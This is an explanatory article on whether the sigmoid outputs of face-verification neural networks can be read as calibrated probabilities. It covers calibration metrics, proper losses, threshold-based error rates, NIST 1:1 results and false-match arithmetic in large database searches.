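# Can a neural network's sigmoid output be read as a probability? Calibration in face verification and other match decisions

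## How a network scores a pair of faces, and what calibration means

Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of its camera with the face its owner enrolled, and a border gate does it when it compares a traveller with a passport photograph. Current systems use a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings (weights) that developers tune on examples with known answers. The software returns one number for each pair of images. In some designs, that number is the output of a sigmoid function, which turns any input into a value between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability.

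An output of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance that the two images show the same person only if about nine in ten of the pairs that receive 0.9 are matches. Statisticians call outputs with this property calibrated. A network can be very good at telling people apart without being calibrated, so accuracy figures alone do not show whether its outputs can be read as probabilities.

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, defines verification and identification in the usual way. Verification (one-to-one matching) checks a face against one specific known face, while identification (one-to-many matching) searches a database for anyone who fits. NIST, the US standards agency, which also tests face recognition software, gives unlocking a smartphone and checking a passport as examples of verification. According to the National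 Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), an identification search very commonly compares the face one-to-one with every face in the database and then sorts the results, although a sizeable minority of search algorithms work differently and produce different scores. This section focuses on single pairs.

### From two photographs to one number

Face recognition software works in three stages. First, a detector finds the face, crops it and shrinks it to a small square, such as 112 by 112 pixels. Next, a neural network called the feature extractor turns that square into a list of numbers, the embedding (also called a "template" or "feature vector"). Finally, a comparator takes two embeddings and returns a single number for how alike they are. The comparator has to measure degrees of similarity because, as the National Academies point out, no two photographs of a face are identical.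 Lighting, expression, head position and camera noise change the picture, so a test for an exact match, like the one used for passwords, would reject everybody.

Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) tried both common ways of building the comparator in their influential paper *DeepFace*. They trained a network to name the person in each of four million images of more than 4,000 people. They then removed the final layer, which did the naming, and used the output of the layer beneath it as the embedding. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and they scaled each one to length 1.

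Their simplest comparison multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. For arrows of length 1 this sum is the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings a and b of any length, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of products and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Arrows that point the same way have a cosine of 1, arrows at right angles have 0, and opposite arrows have −1. Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, describe the standard way to turn this into a decision: pick a threshold somewhere between −1 and 1 that yields the false match rate one is willing to accept (the share of impostor pairs, pairs of different people, that the system calls a match), and declare a match whenever the cosine reaches it. There is no sigmoid anywhere in this design. The same goes for the approach in *ArcFace* (2019), by Deng,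 Guo and colleagues, which the National Academies describe as having become the "go to" approach in the field. Training there also consists of assigning single images to identities, with an extra angular margin that makes the task harder and so forces images of one person closer together. Nobody gives the network pairs marked "match" or "no match".

The other comparator in *DeepFace* is a twin network, usually called a Siamese network. Taigman and colleagues made two copies of the trained network with identical weights and fed one image of the pair to each. They took the absolute difference between the two embeddings, number by number, and passed the differences to one final unit whose output stands for "same" or "not same". That unit computes a weighted sum and puts it through the sigmoid:

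z = b + Σ αᵢ |f₁[i] − f₂[i]|, and then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here f₁ and f₂ are the embeddings, the αᵢ are learned weights, and b is a constant that such layers usually include. The number z is the logit. Inverting the sigmoid gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so if p is a true probability, the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds.

The two designs can give the same pair of faces very different scores. Suppose each embedding has only three numbers: (0.6, 0, 0.8) for Ann's passport photograph, (0.8, 0, 0.6) for a new picture of Ann, and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for a picture of Beth. Suppose also that every weight in the twin network is −10 and the constant is 5. The two pictures of Ann have a cosine of 0.96. Their absolute differences add up to 0.4, which gives a logit of 1 and a sigmoid output of 0.73. Ann's passport photograph and Beth's picture have a cosine of 0.64, a logit of −7 and a sigmoid output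 of 0.0009. Both designs rank the pairs in the same order, but if the cosines were read as probabilities, Ann and Beth would seem more likely than not to be the same person.

Training sets the weights of the twin network by means of a loss, a penalty that the training procedure tries to make as small as possible on average. The usual choice, and the one in *DeepFace*, is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

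with y = 1 for a genuine pair (two images of one person) and y = 0 for an impostor pair. Only one of the two terms is ever active. An output of 0.9 costs 0.105 if the pair is genuine and 2.303 if it is not; an output of 0.99 on an impostor pair costs 4.605. Confident errors are expensive, and the penalty has no upper limit. To keep the network from merely memorising the training pairs, Taigman and colleagues let this stage of training alter only the two topmost layers.

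Some systems combine the two designs. Salvador and colleagues describe one, by Terhörst and colleagues, that leaves the embeddings unchanged but replaces the cosine with a small extra network trained with cross-entropy. A quoted "score" can therefore be on any of three scales.

| Scale | Range | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | any real number | 0 corresponds to a sigmoid output of 0.5; −4 corresponds to 0.018, or odds of about 1 to 55 if the output is a true probability |
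| Sigmoid output | 0 to 1 | 0.5 is the midpoint; a chance of a match only if the outputs are calibrated |
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | 0 means that the embeddings point in unrelated directions; it is neither "no chance" nor "even chance" |

The range of a score doesn't reveal how it was computed. The embeddings in *DeepFace* contain no negative numbers, so their cosines lie between 0 and 1 without any sigmoid. Commercial developers use many ranges. The National Academies list [0, 100], [0, 19000], [2, 3] and [0.6, 0.9] beside the common [0, 1], and report that some developers arrange for nearly all scores to land at the two ends. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023), the specification for NIST's one-to-one test, requires a face algorithm to return a higher number for more similar faces but allows any non-negative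 value for a valid comparison. A vendor's score of 0.97 might therefore be a sigmoid output, a cosine or a rescaled version of either.

### Calibration

For a system that outputs a number p for each pair, calibration is the condition

P(match | output = p) = p, for every value p that occurs.

In other words, of all the pairs that received the output p, a share p are genuine. Salvador and colleagues state the condition in this form for face pairs. Much of the research on neural networks in general uses a closely related condition. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, look at the class a network picks and its confidence in that pick, so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. On that definition, a match output of 0.1 counts as 90 per cent confidence in "no match" and is grouped with outputs of 0.9.

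Judging whether a system is calibrated requires many pairs. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates this with two cases that both receive 0.7. One is positive and the other negative, so the output is off by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.7 in the second. But if ten cases receive 0.7 and seven of them are positive, the outputs are perfectly calibrated for those ten. The same reasoning applies to weather forecasts. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote the British Met Office's explanation that an 80 per cent forecast of rain was not wrong just because the day stayed dry; one has to look at a long run of days with that forecast.

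Calibration is defined for a particular population of pairs, so a system calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. Suppose half the pairs in a test are genuine, while at a certain checkpoint almost all of them are. The network returns the same output for the same two photographs in both places, but the share of genuine pairs among those with that output will generally differ.

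### Measuring the gap

Real outputs rarely repeat exactly, so analysts group similar ones into bins, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin they compute the average output and the share of pairs that really match, then plot the share against the average in a reliability diagram. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration. Overconfidence puts points below the diagonal at the upper end, where fewer pairs match than predicted, and above it at the lower end, where more do. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce an early example, a 1920 table in which a forecaster named Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent, 8 (53 per cent) were followed by rain, so the forecasts in that bin had been slightly too low.

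Now take a face system, with invented figures. It gives 1,000 pairs outputs close to 0.9, and 700 of them turn out to match. The reliability diagram has a point at 0.9 across and 0.7 up, which leaves a gap of 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure that Guo and colleagues use, averages such gaps over all bins, with each bin weighted by its size. In the version for match outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share of matches in bin b − average output in bin b|,

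where n_b is the number of pairs in the bin and N the number in the whole test. If the 1,000 pairs are the whole test, the ECE is 0.2. Add 9,000 pairs with outputs near 0.05, of which 450 match, and the new bin has no gap at all; the ECE drops to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Yet a user who relies on an output of 0.9 is exactly as badly off as before. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues therefore also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which stays at 0.2. (ECE has other weaknesses, its dependence on the choice of bins among them.)

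The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the output and the outcome, coded 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. (Brier's original formula counted both classes and gave twice this figure.) For the 1,000 pairs at 0.9, the 700 genuine pairs contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the 300 impostor pairs 0.9² = 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. If the system had output 0.7 for all of them, the average would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 calibration gap, and relabelling the outputs would remove it. The remaining 0.21 arises because the system gave the same number to genuine and impostor pairs, which no relabelling can separate. Silva Filho and colleagues call the 0.04 calibration loss and the 0.21 refinement loss.

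Cross-entropy splits in the same way. On these pairs it averages 0.765 when the network outputs 0.9 and 0.611 when it outputs 0.7. It penalizes isolated errors much more heavily than the Brier score does because, as Lane notes, a single output of zero for the correct answer makes the whole average infinite. In face data, one wrong identity label could cause this.

### Why good ranking is not enough

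In a hypothetical test of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 are genuine, so the base rate is 0.1. One model outputs 0.6 for every genuine pair and 0.4 for every impostor pair. With the threshold at 0.5, it makes no errors. But it is badly calibrated, because all of the pairs at 0.6 match and none of the pairs at 0.4 do. Its ECE is 0.4, and it is underconfident on every pair. A second model ignores the photographs and outputs 0.1 for every pair. Because one pair in ten matches, this model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it is useless for telling genuine pairs from impostor pairs.

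The model that never errs has a Brier score of 0.16, while the one that ignores the pictures scores 0.09. Lower is better, so anyone choosing by Brier score alone would pick the wrong model. However, the first model's entire penalty is calibration loss, which mapping 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 would eliminate. No remapping can make the second model distinguish matches from non-matches, because it gives every pair the same score.

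The same separation explains why published accuracy tests give little information about calibration. Applying an increasing function to every score keeps the scores in the same order, and Salvador and colleagues point out that applying it to the threshold as well leaves every decision unchanged. NIST reports the accuracy of one-to-one algorithms chiefly as curves that plot missed matches against false matches as the threshold moves. If a developer squared every score before submission, the curve would stay the same, but an output of 0.9 would become 0.81. Accuracy and calibration also don't reliably improve together. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on a standard set of images in 100 categories. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was much further from its accuracy.

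### Four views of the number

People who work with match scores disagree about how to interpret a sigmoid output of, say, 0.9. Some read it as the probability of a match, because cross-entropy training on labelled pairs pushes outputs towards the frequencies in the data. Others treat it only as a score, useful for ranking pairs and for comparing with a threshold chosen from measured error rates. Still others hold that it becomes a probability after post-hoc calibration, which fits a function from scores to match frequencies on separate labelled pairs like those in the intended use. Forensic scientists in particular favour a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is for a genuine pair than for an impostor pair. Whoever knows the rest of the case then supplies the base rate.

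## The view that the output is a probability

Anyone who reads a sigmoid output of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of a match can cite the theorem that the outputs that minimise the average cross-entropy are the true probabilities. The argument applies to any network that ends in a sigmoid and learns from pairs labelled "match" or "no match", such as the twin network in *DeepFace*. It doesn't apply to a plain cosine score, because training doesn't push the cosine itself towards the share of matches.

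### From the loss to the probability

Take all the pairs of photographs that give the network the same input x, and write η for the share of them that are genuine. This share can lie strictly between 0 and 1, since two blurred pictures may fit one person about as well as they fit two brothers. If the network outputs p for these pairs, its average cross-entropy on them is

L(p) = −η ln p − (1 − η) ln(1 − p),

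and the slope of this curve is

L′(p) = (p − η) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when p is below η and positive when p is above it. The curve therefore has a single lowest point, at p = η. *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities* (Miller, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) gives the example of 100 patients with the same symptom, 90 of whom have a certain disease. The average loss is 0.362 if the output is 0.8 for every patient, 0.325 if it is 0.9, and 0.470 if it is 0.99.

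The same reasoning holds at every input, so a network that could produce any output at any input would reach its lowest possible loss by giving the true probability everywhere, and it would then be calibrated. But a calibrated network doesn't necessarily give the true probability at every input. The model that gave every pair the base rate, regardless of the photographs, was also calibrated.

Squared error is also minimised at the true probability. Its average at x is η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p², with slope 2(p − η), which is zero only at p = η. Statisticians call a loss proper if the true probability minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other output does equally well. Reid and Williamson (2018) explain in *Composite Binary Losses* that, for every differentiable proper loss, this slope is (p − η) multiplied by a weight w(p) that is never negative. For squared error the weight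 is constant. For cross-entropy it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at an output of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so the same difference between p and η produces a much steeper slope when the output is near 0 or 1.

Many reasonable-looking losses are not proper. The average absolute error, η(1 − p) + (1 − η)p, is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at 0 or 1 whenever η differs from a half. For the 100 patients, 90 of whom are affected, the best output would be 1. Miller and colleagues use the fourth power of the error as their counterexample. Setting the slope of its average to zero shows that the odds of the best output are the cube root of the true odds. For the same patients, the true odds are 9 and the cube root is 2.08, so a perfectly trained network would output 0.68. Counting wrong decisions doesn't single out the true probability either, because at a threshold of 0.5 every output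 above 0.5 leads to the same decision.

### Where the sigmoid comes from

The sigmoid has a better justification than keeping the output between 0 and 1. Let x be a single measurement on a pair, let f₁ and f₀ be its probability densities among genuine and impostor pairs, and let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule,

P(match | x) = π f₁(x) / (π f₁(x) + (1 − π) f₀(x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) + ln(π/(1 − π)).

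So the probability is always the sigmoid of the log odds, whatever the densities. What remains is whether the network can compute z. Suppose that both densities are Gaussian (bell curves) with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same variance σ². The terms in x² then cancel, leaving

z = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) x + (μ₀² − μ₁²)/(2σ²) + ln(π/(1 − π)).

This is a weight times x plus a constant, which is what a final unit feeds into its sigmoid. For example, suppose the means are 0.5 for genuine pairs and 0.1 for impostor pairs, the standard deviation is 0.2 for both, and the base rate is one half. Then z = 10x − 3, so a measurement of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.5, and a measurement of 0.5 gives 0.88. With many measurements and one covariance matrix Σ for both classes, the weights become Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and z is still a weighted sum plus a constant.

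If the variances differ, an x² term remains in the log ratio, and a single unit fed with x can no longer give the exact probability. A small extra layer can largely correct this. Ito and Srinivasan show in *Bayesian decision theory on three layered neural networks* that a network with a sigmoid output and few hidden units can approximate the probability whenever the log ratio is a low-degree polynomial, as it is for most familiar distributions.

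### The early statements

The idea took hold in neural network research around 1990. Baum and Wilczek, in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, had proposed defining the outputs as probabilities and training on the log likelihood. Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, a conference paper published in 1990, took the probability of each class given the input as the desired output. Bridle recommended the sigmoid for yes-or-no events and introduced the name "softmax" for its extension to several classes. The paper also stated the Gaussian result above and gave a formula that shows how training works. For a sigmoid with cross-entropy it reads

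∂loss/∂z = p − y,

the output minus the label. Averaged over pairs with the same input, this is p − η, so the upward and downward pushes on the logit balance only when the output equals the share of matches.

Richard and Lippmann (1991) gave the fullest early defence of this view in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. They gave short proofs that networks trained with squared error or cross-entropy estimate these probabilities, crediting Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook for the two-class squared-error case and a 1990 paper by Hampshire and Pearlmutter for cross-entropy. They complained that colleagues treated outputs as yes-or-no values that should be near 0 or 1.

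Richard and Lippmann also checked the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. In one problem, the density of each class had two humps, interleaved with those of the other class, so the probability of class 1 rose and fell as the input increased. A network with 24 hidden units, trained on 4,000 examples per class, followed this curve closely where examples were plentiful and less closely where they were rare. The fit was worse with fewer examples (3,000 or 1,000 per class) or fewer hidden units (12 or 4). Training with squared error worked about as well as training with cross-entropy, even for probabilities near 0 and 1, where cross-entropy weights errors more heavily. These results support the theorem, but on an easy problem, since each example was a single number and a pair of small face images contains tens of thousands.

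### What the proof takes for granted

The proof applies only if the network is flexible enough to output η at every input, there is enough data for the average training loss to approximate the average loss over the population, training reaches the minimum, and the pairs the network is used on come from the same population as the training pairs. Richard and Lippmann state most of these conditions. Their simulations show what happens when data or hidden units run short, and they report that accuracy was fairly sensitive to the training step size.

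In face verification, the developer chooses the mixture of genuine and impostor pairs in the training set, and the network learns the probability of a match in that mixture. Ten photographs of each of 1,000 people yield 45,000 genuine pairs and 49,950,000 impostor pairs, about 1,110 impostor pairs for every genuine one. No real checkpoint has this ratio, and a developer who trains on equal numbers of each has only chosen a different one. Richard and Lippmann give a simple correction for a changed base rate. They also warn against selecting frequently confused examples for training, because this distorts the probabilities. Filling the training set with look-alikes to make the network more discerning distorts them in this way.

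The probability in the proof is the probability that a pair is labeled a match in the training set, so wrong identity labels carry over into the outputs. Reid and Williamson prove that no convex proper loss is robust to wrong labels. This includes cross-entropy, which is convex as a function of the logit.

### A proper loss with a miscalibrated result

Many people believe that a proper loss is enough by itself for calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) quotes the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, which explains that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises cross-entropy. Logistic regression is the simplest model with a sigmoid output, a single unit applied to the raw measurements. The paper refutes the guide's claim with an example that has just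 one measurement.

Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest expected cross-entropy is roughly 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)), which rises from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1. At any output between those two values, half of the cases are positive, so an output of 0.75 is much too high. An output of 0.85 is too low, because every case with that output is positive.

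This S-shaped curve is the best fit for the entire population, so its miscalibration does not come from a shortage of data or a failure of training. It is miscalibrated even though its average output equals the base rate. Logistic regression can also represent a model that outputs 0.5 for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated, but minimising cross-entropy selects the S-shaped curve because it has a lower loss.

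In this example, a relabelling that replaces outputs below 0.19 with 0, those above 0.81 with 1 and everything in between with 0.5 cuts the average cross-entropy from about 0.42 to 0.35. Błasiok and colleagues state more generally that, for a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs lowers its expected loss. If an output is miscalibrated, changing it to the actual match rate lowers the loss, as changing 0.9 to 0.7 did in the earlier example, where only 70 per cent of those pairs matched. If the outputs are calibrated, each one is already the best single number for the pairs that share it, so no relabelling can lower the loss.

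This asks for much less than the original proof did. The network need not come anywhere near the true probability at each input; it only has to leave nothing for a relabelling to gain. Since no real network meets even that condition exactly, Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version, limited to gentle relabellings, whose adjustment never changes faster than the output itself. Let G be the largest reduction in expected squared error that a gentle relabelling can achieve. Let S be the smooth calibration error, a measure that avoids bins by testing whether the errors (outcome minus output) line up with any slowly varying function of the output. Then

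S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

If no gentle adjustment of the output can reduce the squared error by more than 0.0001, for instance, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for cross-entropy when the adjustment is made to the logit.

Deep networks arguably come close to meeting the condition. A few extra layers are enough to carry out a gentle relabelling, so a network with spare layers could have found any easy gain during training, and a developer who saw one could have added a layer. Logistic regression cannot learn such a relabelling because its logit must be a weighted sum of the measurements. In face verification, a comparator made of one sigmoid unit on top of fixed embeddings is a logistic regression on the differences between them, however deep the network that produced the embeddings, and it can fail in the same way as the example. Błasiok and colleagues present the argument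 about deep networks as a heuristic, without a complete proof for networks trained in the usual way. They also stress that the condition concerns the loss on new cases. Training minimises the loss on the training cases, and the two losses can differ greatly when the data set is small.

### Overconfidence from limited data

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect of limited data on logistic regression. The labels come from a logistic model of the same form as the one being fitted, the fit reaches the true minimum of the training loss, and new cases come from the same population as the training examples. The only departure from ideal conditions is that the number of examples, n, is finite. Each example has d measurements, so the model has d weights to estimate.

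Even here the fitted model is overconfident at every output above 0.5, and by symmetry at every output below it. When d and n are both large and d/n is small, the gap between an output p and the observed frequency is approximately

p − P(positive | output = p) ≈ C_p · d/n,

where C_p is positive and depends on the output. Twice as many examples halve the gap but don't change its direction. In simulations with 100 measurements and between 400 and 10,000 examples, that is, with d/n from 0.25 down to 0.01, the model was overconfident at every ratio, and the observed curves almost coincided with the predicted ones.

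The fitted weights can differ from the true ones in size and in direction. If they point the right way but are 20 per cent too large, every logit is also 20 per cent too large, and an output of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of 0.86. If they point slightly the wrong way, cases with the same output have different true logits. Because the sigmoid flattens out above 0.5, a true logit above the average raises the probability by less than one equally far below the average reduces it, so the average true probability of these cases falls.

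This effect doesn't appear in classical statistics, which holds d fixed while n grows, because in that limit the error is about as likely to be positive as negative. Bai and colleagues also found overconfidence in real data when they fitted a five-class version to 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, a ratio of 0.12. The theorem covers only fits without regularisation, a penalty on large weights that generally reduces overconfidence. Bai and colleagues produced slight underconfidence with a specially designed substitute for the sigmoid, so overconfidence isn't inevitable, but this happened only for outputs between 0.50 and 0.51.

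A face comparator with 512 weights would have a ratio of about 0.1 if it were trained on 5,000 pairs. With 5 million pairs, the ratio would be about 0.0001 and the effect would hardly be noticeable. But the theorem assumes independent examples, and pairs built from the same photographs are not independent. The 50 million pairs in the earlier example come from only 10,000 photographs of 1,000 people, so counting pairs overstates the amount of data.

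The situation is worse when a model can separate all the training pairs perfectly, as large networks often can. Cross-entropy then has no minimum, because doubling every logit always lowers the training loss. As training continues, the outputs move closer to 0 and 1, even where the true probability is 0.7. Stopping training early or penalising large weights limits this drift, among other things.

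### Large networks and subgroups

A second theorem concerns multicalibration, which is stricter than calibration over the whole population. Outputs must be right on average within many subgroups at once, including subgroups defined partly by the output itself. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers every subgroup that a network with k nodes (units) could pick out from the input and the output. It proves that a network with the lowest squared error among all networks of n nodes is multicalibrated for these subgroups to within √α, except for at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

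The proof resembles the relabelling argument. If a network's outputs are off by more than the tolerance in some subgroup, attaching the small network that identifies the subgroup and correcting the outputs there lowers the squared error by more than α. The corrected network is only slightly larger. The best achievable squared error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so there can't be many sizes at which a few more nodes lower it by more than α. At any other size, a network with such errors in a subgroup can't be the best of its size.

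With k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.01, α is 0.0001 and at most 1.02 million sizes are unlucky, about 1 per cent of all sizes up to 100 million nodes. The tolerance applies to the error multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population, so outputs for people who appear in a tenth of all pairs could still be off by 0.1 on average. The theorem also concerns only the best network of a given size over the whole population. It doesn't cover the network that ordinary training finds or how much data training needs, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks".

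### What is left of the case

The view is right that training with cross-entropy or squared error targets the true probability, and that the sigmoid is the correct last step for any network that can compute the log odds. It is also right that a network can come close to calibration without learning the true probability for each pair of faces. But the loss function alone doesn't justify reading 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance, since logistic regression can reach its lowest possible loss and still give wrong probabilities.

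A developer can test a network's calibration by fitting a simple remapping of its outputs on labelled pairs held out from training, then checking whether the remapping lowers the cross-entropy on a further set of pairs. A clear drop means that the original outputs were not calibrated, even if theory predicts that such a network will be. If the outputs pass, reading them as probabilities is still tied to the mix of matching and non-matching pairs in the test, which the developer of a face system usually chooses.

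## The view that the output is only a score to be cut at a threshold

People who test and run face recognition systems mostly use the output only to rank pairs by similarity, not as a probability, and they promise an error rate at a stated threshold. *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests (Grother, 2026), illustrates this with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 Idemia algorithm gave the pair a score of 6803.72, and a 2025 Paravision algorithm gave it 0.4118. Both scores are strong matches, because on either algorithm fewer than one impostor pair in two million scores that high. A 2014 NEC algorithm gave the pair 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but counts as a failed match, because about one impostor pair in 500 reaches 0.562 on that algorithm.

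### Angular-margin training

This view suits the way developers now train face networks. *ArcFace* and its relatives give each training identity a direction of its own in the embedding space, called its centre. For one image, the loss given in *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) amounts to

loss = −ln [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / (e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ)) ],

where θ is the angle between the image's embedding and the centre of its own identity, the θⱼ are its angles to all the other centres, s is a scaling factor and m is the margin.

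Suppose s is 64, m is 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), and there are only two identities. An image lies 50 degrees from its own centre and 75 degrees from the other. Without the margin, the loss would be practically zero, so training would leave the image where it is. With the margin, the formula treats the 50 degrees as 79, so the image counts as closer to the wrong centre and the loss is about 4. Training therefore keeps pulling the image towards its own centre long after the network has identified it correctly.

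The fraction in the brackets is a kind of probability, but it concerns which training identity an image shows, and the margin distorts it by design. Developers discard the centres after training because the system's future users aren't among those identities, which leaves only the embeddings and their cosines. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, note that such losses bring matching images closer together than non-matching ones, without any assumption about absolute distances. A cosine of 0.4 can therefore be typical of genuine pairs on one network and of look-alikes on another.

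### Why rescaling changes nothing

The sigmoid is an increasing function, so applying it to both the scores and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged. A developer who wants scores between 0 and 1 might convert the cosine, s, with 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − 0.4))), which turns a cosine of 0.4 into 0.5. Another might put the midpoint at 0.2, which turns the same cosine into 0.98. If each converts the same cosine threshold with their own formula, the two products accept and reject the same pairs. They are therefore equally accurate, even though one displays "50 per cent" and the other "98 per cent" for a pair with a cosine of 0.4.

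### Setting the threshold

The operator starts from a policy, such as letting through at most one impostor pair in 10,000. Someone then scores a large set of impostor pairs, say a million, and sorts the scores from the highest down. A threshold just above the 101st score lets 100 of the million pairs through, which is the permitted share. The two error rates at a threshold T are

FMR(T) = impostor pairs scoring T or more / all impostor pairs,

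FNMR(T) = genuine pairs scoring below T / all genuine pairs.

Testers set the threshold using only the impostor pairs, then measure the share of genuine pairs it misses. Unlike a probability, the rates of false and missed matches do not depend on the ratio of genuine to impostor pairs, which is the main practical reason for preferring them.

The same policy leads to different thresholds for different algorithms. For a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000, Grother shows a threshold of 30.7 for one algorithm and 228.3 for another.

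The measured rate also depends on which impostors are in the test. NIST's current one-to-one tests pair people only with others of the same sex. Adding mixed-sex pairs, which are usually easy to tell apart, would lower the measured false match rate, so a laxer threshold would seem to satisfy the policy. Grother reports that comparing tiny images, 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores for different people, and that both error rates rise as the head turns away from the camera. Rates at a fixed threshold also differ between demographic groups. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, its phone-unlocking system, but warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

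### Current results from NIST

NIST reports the share of genuine pairs that each algorithm misses at a fixed false match rate. The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's results as of October 19, 2026, by Neurotechnology, a developer that has its own entry in the tests. The results cover one algorithm from each of 451 developers, though not every developer has a result for every image type.

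| Images compared | False match rate | Missed matches, best | Missed matches, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border photo, head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
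| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Border officers take the border photos with webcams, often in a hurry and in poor light. The kiosks take photos unsupervised, and many show the face tilted down or partly cut off. Even the best algorithm misses about one genuine pair in 30 with kiosk photos, at a false match rate ten times higher than the one used for visa and border photos.

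The gap between the best algorithm and the median one is just as wide. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photos in an earlier edition of the test, and missed 1.08 per cent of genuine pairs. That is nearly four times the current leader's rate. The leaders' results therefore may not reflect the accuracy of the product that a given airport or police force owns.

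### How much a clean test proves

Rates of one in a million take enormous tests to establish. Suppose a system makes no false match in n independent impostor comparisons. If its true false match rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n comparisons produce no false matches, the true rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand comparisons without a false match therefore only show that the rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, and supporting a claim of one in a million takes three million. A single false match raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

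Independent pairs are hard to get. Photographs of 2,450 people, one each, yield three million different pairs, but these are not independent, because each person appears in 2,449 of them. One unusually average face or one blurred photograph can therefore affect thousands of results. If the tester uses every photograph only once, there are 1,225 pairs, and a test with no false matches puts an upper bound of about 0.24 per cent on the false match rate. This is why it matters that NIST's mugshot and border sets each cover more than a million people.

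### From one comparison to a search

A rate that is negligible at a passport gate can be unusable in a database search. If a search compares one photograph with N stored images of other people, and each comparison has the same independent chance FMR of a false match, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ,

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Grother works through a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats, at a false match rate of one in a million. A search of one innocent visitor goes wrong once in 2,000 times, which seems rare, but with 10,000 visitors a day it means five false alarms daily.

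Police databases are far larger. FACES, a system run by a Florida sheriff's office, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs. The figure comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after a face search. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that many images returns

38,500,000 × 0.000001 = 38.5

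false matches on average, and a search without any is practically impossible. If the database also holds one picture of the person the police want, and the system finds it, about one match in 39 is right.

The operator would need a false match rate of about one in 3.8 billion comparisons to keep false matches to one search in a hundred. Demonstrating that rate by the 3/n rule would take more than 11 billion independent comparisons without a false match. This calculation doesn't apply to every product. Grother notes that with some search algorithms, the share of searches that produce a false match stays roughly constant as the database grows.

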